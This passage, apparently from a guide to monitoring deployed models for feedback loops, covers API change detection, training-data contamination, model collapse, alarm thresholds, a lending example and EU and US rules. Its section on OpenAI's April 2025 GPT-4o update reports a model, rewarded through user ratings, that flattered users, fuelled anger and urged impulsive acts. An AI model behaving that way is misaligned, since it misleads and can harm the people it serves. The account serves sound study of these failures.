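Servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can alter how numbers are rounded enough to change a word. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on software designed to prevent this. It helped when traffic was light, but heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold. They don't claim that batching explains the noise at the commercial providers.

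Average quality can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, producing 6,930 answers. There was no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores and moved the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study covers only one problem and one model, but it gives teams good reason to compare scores from the same time of day and day of the week. It doesn't contradict Zhu and Zhang, who measured whether individual answers repeat exactly.

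*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect provider updates using prompts for which the model gives two first words almost equal probability. At temperature zero, a tiny change to the model usually makes it return the same one of those words every time. Suppose each of five such prompts used to produce its two words equally often, and the team now sends each prompt three times. The chance that an unchanged model gives three identical answers to every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

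Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) once a day for 23 days, and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method could be used on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, because they found no suitable prompts for the rest. If a provider reveals the probabilities of its model's words, a team can use those instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning this way.

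A confirmed update doesn't rule out feedback, because the provider may have trained the new version on users' ratings of the old one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence it had before the launch:

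| Evidence | Result | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Counted in favour of launch |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Counted in favour of launch |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" | Overruled by the positive results |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process | – |

The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward in training. A model trained to get good ratings will probably do well on such a test even if it has other faults.

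Much of this was a training fault. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback entered training through ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

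The account describes only one pass through the loop, from ratings to a new model. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version within days, before any approving ratings it attracted could train an even more sycophantic successor. The company saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It also noticed that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. ChatGPT's own behaviour may have contributed to this shift in inputs, but the shift developed too slowly for the April update to have caused it.

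OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and let some users try certain updates before launch. Most of these measures are checks before release, but in this case two days of monitoring early use and user feedback after the launch led OpenAI to act.

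### A phrase that returned through training data

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a loop that didn't depend on users' ratings. It reported that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which didn't alarm the company at first. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as other answers contained. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the word had simply become fashionable online.

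The habit came from a reward for playful style, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit and helped spread it to other personalities. OpenAI found many examples mentioning these creatures in the training data for GPT-5.5, which used the word "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The company didn't report training a model without those examples, so it is unclear how much the loop added to the effect of the original reward.

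### Excess words in scientific papers

Text that people publish with a model's help can end up in later training sets. Researchers have measured its spread in scientific papers by counting words that chatbots favour. They project each word's frequency from the years before ChatGPT and attribute the excess over that projection to language models. The projection takes the place of a holdout group, because nobody can observe what scientists would have written without chatbots.

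Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this method to 1.19 million biomedical papers. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Let β be the share of abstracts written with a model's help, q the observed frequency of a word, p its expected frequency in human writing and m its frequency in assisted writing. Then

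q = (1 − β)p + βm, so β = (q − p)/(m − p) ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

For "these", the lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues raise the bound by counting abstracts that contain any of a large set of favoured words. When nearly every assisted abstract contains one, m is close to 1, so the bound approximates the share of assisted abstracts.

Lee studied 398,296 Korean-language abstracts in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used an earlier version of the method on engineering abstracts.

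| Texts | Period | Share showing signs of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, full text | December 2025 | 89% |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | 2025 | 27% |
| Korean abstracts, Lee's lower bound | January–August 2026 | At least 33% |
| Korean abstracts, with Holzwarth and colleagues' method | January–August 2026 | 72% |

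The last two rows describe the same abstracts, so the choice of method can more than double the figure. Lee checked the projection by applying it to years before ChatGPT, when the excess should have been zero. It was at most 2.9 points, compared with 33 points for 2026. When Lee counted only the words that three language models all classified as stylistic, the 2026 excess fell to 14.7 points, so some of the 33 may reflect new research topics.

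The projection becomes less reliable each year. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may start to copy chatbots' vocabulary or deliberately avoid it. The words that models favour also change. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "crucial" appeared in 9.9% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2024 and 7.9% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. If a monitor uses a fixed word list, the arrival of a new generation of models could look like a decline in model use.

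These studies identify the effect of language models in general, not of any one system, because scientists use many models and those models overuse many of the same words. Lee had five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and a Korean developer, write 1,437 abstracts, and they reproduced many of the words that had become more common in real abstracts. A provider that wants to measure its own contribution would have to match published text with its logs, or track a phrase that only its model overuses.

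### Model collapse and the data for the next model

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce text that no longer resembles it, which they called *model collapse*. Druck and Smith illustrate this with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, which happens about 16% of the time, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse can be avoided by keeping the original data and adding each generation's synthetic data to it.

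*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) accepts both results. It describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that accumulated real data can reduce it. Other papers express less confidence in this remedy. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) says that keeping the original data slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers define collapse differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

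A team monitoring training data should track the share of real text as well as its amount. In the experiments in *ForTIFAI* (2025), each of six stages added new real data and discarded nothing, but the real share still fell from 100% to 15% because synthetic text accumulated faster. The team should also check whether rare topics and phrasings are disappearing, since average quality may not reveal their loss.

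Deleting all text that looks synthetic is risky. *SynthSentry* (2026), which presents a detector for synthetic training text, found that contamination caused no loss of accuracy in its test. The test therefore could not show a benefit from removing the flagged text, but it did show the danger of removing too much. It is safer to label each document with its source and date and to keep an untouched collection from before 2022, which can also be used to measure how often the detector is wrong.

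## Deciding when to investigate and how to respond

After an alarm, the team has to decide whether investigating is worth the effort and, if it finds a real shift, whether the shift needs fixing. The team should agree on rules for both decisions before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to defend the model.

### Setting the alarm threshold

An inquiry is worth starting if

p × L × d > C,

where p is the probability that the alarm reflects a harmful shift, L is the harm per week while the shift continues, d is the number of weeks by which an inquiry would shorten it, and C is the cost of the inquiry.

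Suppose a lender expects a harmful feedback loop to cost $15,000 a week and an investigation to cost $20,000 in staff time. Without an investigation, the harm would continue until the next scheduled review in 12 weeks. Investigating and repairing the loop would take two weeks, which would prevent ten weeks of harm, or $150,000 in losses. The lender should investigate whenever the probability that there is a harmful loop exceeds 20,000/150,000, or about 13%.

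Whether to investigate immediately depends heavily on the consequences of delay. If next week's data would settle the question anyway, the lender should wait, because waiting costs at most $15,000, which is less than the inquiry would cost. A hospital could rarely wait in the same way with a sepsis model, because a week of missed warnings might lead to deaths.

The control limit also depends on how the burden of inquiries compares with the extra harm from missed shifts. The table shows both for three settings of one monitor over 1,000 weeks, assuming that 5% of weeks contain a harmful shift caused by the system's own outputs.

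| False-alarm rate | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms | Harmful shifts missed | Total cost if a miss costs $150,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 40 | 20 | $3.8 million | $30.8 million |
| 5% | 80% | 88 | 10 | $3.3 million | $16.8 million |
| 20% | 95% | 238 | 2.5 | $5.1 million | $8.5 million |

The lender should choose the 5% setting. A team facing ten times the harm should accept a false alarm every five weeks.

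Published thresholds rarely come from such a calculation. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitor for chest X-ray software at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. The monitor was set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the software reports a finding. For each kind of finding, they simulated 5,000 sequences without any change and set the control limit so that about 5% of them crossed it. Defining the shift that matters as a change in odds is sensible, but the 5% is only a statistical convention, and each hospital would need to know its own costs to judge whether that rate is suitable.

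In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) propose more detailed rules for hospitals. Hospitals would investigate when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.1 and retrain when it exceeds 0.2. They would also review a model if its AUROC has fallen by more than 5%, its calibration slope has moved by more than 20%, or its Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities) has risen by more than 15%. They would investigate after a yellow alert, recalibrate after an orange one and return to the previous version after a red one. Al-Horani and Tadesse advise each institution to adjust these thresholds to its patients and its tolerance for risk.

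These rules are proposals rather than test results, and they suit ordinary drift better than feedback from a model's own outputs. A shift can produce a large PSI without being harmful, and AUROC can fall because treatment is working, as in the simulation by Ansari and colleagues. Either change is a reasonable trigger for a review, but not for automatic retraining or rollback.

### How many alarms are real

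Even a good monitor's alarms are often false when harmful shifts are rare. In the 5% setting above, 50 of 1,000 weeks contain a harmful self-caused shift, and the monitor detects 40 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 950 weeks, or about 48. Only 40 of the roughly 88 alarms, or about 46%, are real.

Now suppose the team follows each alarm with a second check that has the same detection and false-alarm rates and makes its errors independently.

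| Evidence | Weeks in 1,000 | Weeks with a harmful shift | Probability of a harmful shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 912.5 | 10 | 1% |
| Alarm | 87.5 | 40 | 46% |
| Alarm, second check negative | 53.1 | 8 | 15% |
| Alarm, second check positive | 34.4 | 32 | 93% |

A confirmed alarm is much more reliable, but requiring confirmation would reduce the share of harmful shifts the team acts on from 80% to 64%. The lender, with its 13% threshold, should investigate after the first alarm, even if the second check is negative.

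Confirming an alarm is more useful when a mistaken response would do more harm. If wrongly withdrawing a good model is four times as bad as wrongly keeping a harmful one, the team should withdraw a model only when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 80%, which takes two independent alarms.

It is hard to make the second check independent of the first, because two tests that read the same corrupted table will raise the same false alarm. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, a confirmed alarm would be real only 57% of the time. A better check uses different data, such as a small random sample of labelled cases or a comparison with a holdout group.

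The 46% figure is also optimistic because it includes only alarms from harmful self-caused shifts and from chance. If another 10% of weeks contained harmless drift, and the monitor detected it as often as it detects harmful shifts, there would be about 163 alarms. Of these, 40 (25%) would concern harmful self-caused shifts.

Too many alarms can also wear out the staff who receive them. Leest and colleagues report from earlier interviews and case studies that poorly calibrated thresholds and over-sensitive two-sample tests cause alert fatigue. If a monitor detects 80% of harmful shifts but staff follow up on only half of the alarms, they act on 40% of harmful shifts.

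### The order of an inquiry

An investigation should begin with the explanations that are quickest to check. If one explains only part of the shift, the team checks whether the next explains the rest.

| Step | Evidence for this explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data fault | The shift disappears when the team repairs the data | The current pipeline reproduces the stored features from old raw records, and new raw records pass the same checks |
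| 2. Release or seasonal change | The new version scores old cases differently, or the same weeks before launch show a similar shift | Both versions score old cases alike, and the shift is outside the seasonal range |
| 3. Known external event | Cases the model never affected shifted at the same time by a similar amount | Unaffected cases did not change |
| 4. Expected effect of the system | The shift has the direction and size the team recorded before launch, and no measure of harm has worsened | The shift is much larger than expected, or harm has increased |
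| 5. Unexplained remainder | A holdout, added noise or a natural experiment shows how much the system caused | The estimated effect is close to zero and precise enough to rule out a harmful one |

Attributing a jump in scores to a new model release can be misleading. The release may explain when the scores jumped, but the team still has to find out why the new version scores people differently. If the reason is that the old version's outputs affected the new version's training data, the jump is part of a feedback loop.

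An external event is the easiest explanation to accept too soon, because some event nearly always coincides with an alarm. The team should check whether the event's timing and size match the shift, and whether it also affected people the model doesn't reach. Seasonal comparisons should use data from years before the model launched.

The team should escalate without waiting to learn the cause in any of these situations:

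- People could suffer serious or irreversible harm.
- The harm is growing faster than the inquiry is progressing.
- The next retraining would spread the shift to a new version.
- The system will soon delete the records the inquiry needs.
- The team may have a legal duty to report the incident.

Monitoring data may be deleted before anyone can analyse them. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. They extracted the data from one of the two trusts too late to re-analyse them, so they could report results on inputs and outputs only for the other. Thirty days would be far too short to investigate a feedback loop that involves loan repayments.

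### Cause and harm are separate questions

The cause of a shift determines which repair will work. The harm determines whether the team needs a repair at all.

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Caused by the system** | Break or weaken the loop. *A high interest rate causes defaults.* | Leave the system alone and update what the monitor expects. *Drivers brake after a collision alert.* |
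| **Not caused by the system** | Adapt the model or limit its use. *Snow makes a crash model inaccurate.* | Record the shift and keep monitoring. *More customers apply each spring, and the model remains accurate.* |

### Responses and their side effects

| Response | What it achieves | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatic retraining | Keeps affected data out of the next version | Ordinary drift goes uncorrected |
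| Restore an earlier version | Removes a problem that a release introduced | Loses real improvements, and people may keep the habits they have formed |
| Add randomisation | Measures the effect and collects outcomes for cases the model would exclude | Gives some people worse decisions |
| Change how outputs are shown | Weakens people's reaction to them | May weaken the benefit, and makes earlier estimates of feedback out of date |
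| Recalibrate | Makes predicted risks match recorded outcomes again | Can reinforce a self-fulfilling loop or hide a successful treatment |
| Withdraw the system | Stops new outputs | Loses the benefit, and the process that replaces it may be worse |

Stopping automatic retraining is usually the best immediate step, because the team can easily reverse it and it changes no one's treatment that day. Changing how the system displays its scores can be only slightly more disruptive. For example, a hospital might ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the score, which would also show how often the score changes their minds.

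Recalibration needs the most caution. If predicting a higher default risk causes more defaults, raising the predictions to match the observed default rate will cause still more defaults. In a hospital, recalibration can do the same damage as retraining on outcomes that treatment has changed.

Each response needs a named person with the authority to order it:

- The engineer on call can stop retraining and preserve records at any hour, without asking permission.
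- The model's owner can restore an earlier version.
- A risk officer, or a clinical safety lead in a hospital, can withdraw the system. This person should not report to the department whose targets the model serves.
- An ethics or compliance officer must approve any randomisation that affects people.

A customer that buys a model from a vendor needs the contractual right and the technical means to switch it off. The authority to switch off a model should not depend on having a bad metric as evidence, because the expert testers who doubted the sycophantic GPT-4o update had no such metric.

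### A lending model, from alarm to decision

A hypothetical lender makes 1,000 one-year loans a week. It charged every borrower 9% interest until it launched a model that predicts the risk of default. It now charges 14% to anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, but refuses nobody. Eighteen months after launch, the lender releases version 2 of the model, trained on the loans from the first six months.

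In the week after the release, 28% of borrowers are charged the higher rate. Version 1 would have charged it to 20% of the 10,000 applicants in the pre-launch sample. The PSI is 0.035, too small to matter by the usual rule of thumb, but with these sample sizes such a difference would almost never occur by chance. The lender estimates a 46% probability of a harmful self-caused shift and starts an inquiry. That same day, the engineer on call stops the next automatic retraining.

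The inquiry first finds a data fault. One supplier has begun to send weekly incomes in a field meant for monthly ones. After the repair, the share is 27%. The lender then runs both versions on old and new applicants:

| Applicants | Version 1: share charged 14% | Version 2: share charged 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch sample | 20% | 25% |
| Current week, after the repair | 22% | 27% |

The applicants account for two points of the rise and the new version for five. When the lender scores applications from the years before the launch, it finds the same two-point rise at this time of year, so it attributes those two points to the season. When it trains version 2's design on pre-launch loans, the share for the pre-launch sample returns to 20%, so the other five points must come from the newer training data.

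The lender rules out unemployment as the main cause of the extra defaults. Local unemployment had risen while those loans were running, but that should have affected borrowers at both interest rates. Among those who paid 9%, 7.1% defaulted, close to the 7% that version 1 had predicted.

Next, the lender checks its written estimate from before launch that the higher interest rate would add about one percentage point to a borrower's risk. It compares about 1,500 borrowers on each side of the cut-off, all within a point of it. The default rate was 14% just below the cut-off and 20% just above. The difference in predicted risk accounts for about one point of the gap, which leaves five points for the interest rate (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.7).

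This explains version 2's scores. The model does not use the interest rate as an input, and its predictions change smoothly with an applicant's features, so it could not reproduce a sudden jump at the cut-off. It attributed some of the extra defaults to similar applicants just below the cut-off, and their higher predicted risk put 50 more people a week above it. If the higher rate raises their risk of default by five percentage points, an average of 2.5 more of them will default. At a combined cost to lender and borrower of $6,000 per default, the harm is $15,000 a week.

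The lender's accounts might show a profit. The higher rate brings in up to $400 more on an average loan of $8,000, or up to $20,000 from the 50 extra borrowers. If the lender bears $4,000 of each default, its extra losses are $10,000. A threshold based on the lender's profits alone would not have justified the inquiry, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the head of lending.

The model's owner restores version 1, which learned only from loans made before the launch. This discards anything useful that version 2 learned, but the defaults at 9% suggest that version 1 is still accurate. The lender decides against recalibrating version 2 because the people it moved above the cutoff will probably default more often than it predicts once they pay 14%. Recalibration would then raise the scores and move more people above the cutoff.

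The inquiry also found a larger problem. Under version 1, the lender charges about 220 borrowers a week the higher rate. If that rate also raises their risk of default by five percentage points, it causes about 11 defaults a week. The score monitor could not detect these because the rate affects repayments, not applications. The evidence from borrowers near the cut-off may not apply to much riskier borrowers, so the risk officer lowers the higher rate to 11% in one region at a time and uses the regions still waiting as the comparison. The lender will check missed payments after three months and defaults after a year, and it will train version 3 to predict risk at the 9% rate.

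### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on feedback loops, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, apply to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures.

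This provision does not mention models that stay fixed while people react to them, and it leaves unclear whether a model that retrains once a quarter "continues to learn". Other parts of Article 15 help fill these gaps by requiring every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from its interaction with people. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of the distribution shifts that a robust model must withstand.

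*Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to run post-market monitoring that is proportionate to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. Financial institutions may include this in the monitoring they already do under financial services law if it gives equivalent protection.

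An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the dates:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | Formally in application since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
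| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Credit assessment is among the Annex III uses, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

Article 72 probably has little practical force before December 2027, even though it was not postponed. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists monitoring as already in force for Annex I products. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. When those sections take effect, the amended Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, so a lender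 that keeps an older design could remain outside Article 72 for longer.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, updated after the July amendment, reports that the Commission had not published the final version.

### What US agencies have published

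In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance advising that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices should generally "have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the plan should include methods for detecting and assessing changes in performance, monitoring of possible causes such as shifts in inputs, and ways to deploy updates and corrections.

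The FDA later asked the public how to measure the performance of deployed devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency listed clinical practice, user behaviour and how a device fits into the workflow as things that can change its performance. A device's own outputs can change all three, so a monitoring plan that follows the request closely would cover some of the ways those outputs can affect the device's later performance.

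In spring 2026 the FDA still planned to finalize the draft, according to MedTech Dive. In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, requesting comments on monitoring after release, among other topics (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI is also one of the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

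In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on plans that let a manufacturer make specified changes to an AI device without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as nonbinding. A manufacturer that expects a device's outputs to affect its later data could use such a plan to set out in advance when it will retrain and on which data.

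In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which proposes categories of monitoring and lists unsolved problems. The report is based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the problems include human–AI feedback loops, model drift, scarce ground-truth data and logs scattered across systems. The report identifies gaps in current methods, so it gives teams no threshold or test to adopt.

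### How often organisations monitor for feedback

There appears to be no published count of how many organisations monitor for feedback, and the available evidence concerns monitoring in general. Leest and colleagues found that organisations widely use information about the surrounding system to monitor their models, but often unsystematically. Engineers write rules from their own judgement, such as an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. They often record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes, so the only explanation of an alert may be lost when an engineer leaves.

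Hospitals seem to be no further ahead. Luis and colleagues describe hospital monitoring as often manual and reactive, based on users' informal comments, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. Rao and colleagues quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. A feedback loop that slowly improves a model's recorded accuracy would give users little to complain about and might never lead to an adverse event report.

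The trial by Luis and colleagues monitored one possible route for feedback, the readers' response to the software. At each trust, four radiographers or radiologists accepted or rejected the software's findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a machine's output, but the readers may instead have learned when the software was right. Nobody can tell which from agreement alone. The X-rays were old, so the decisions affected no patients, and some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform. Rising agreement would matter in routine use, where readers' reports often serve as the labels for judging the software, because any mistakes the readers accepted would be counted as correct.
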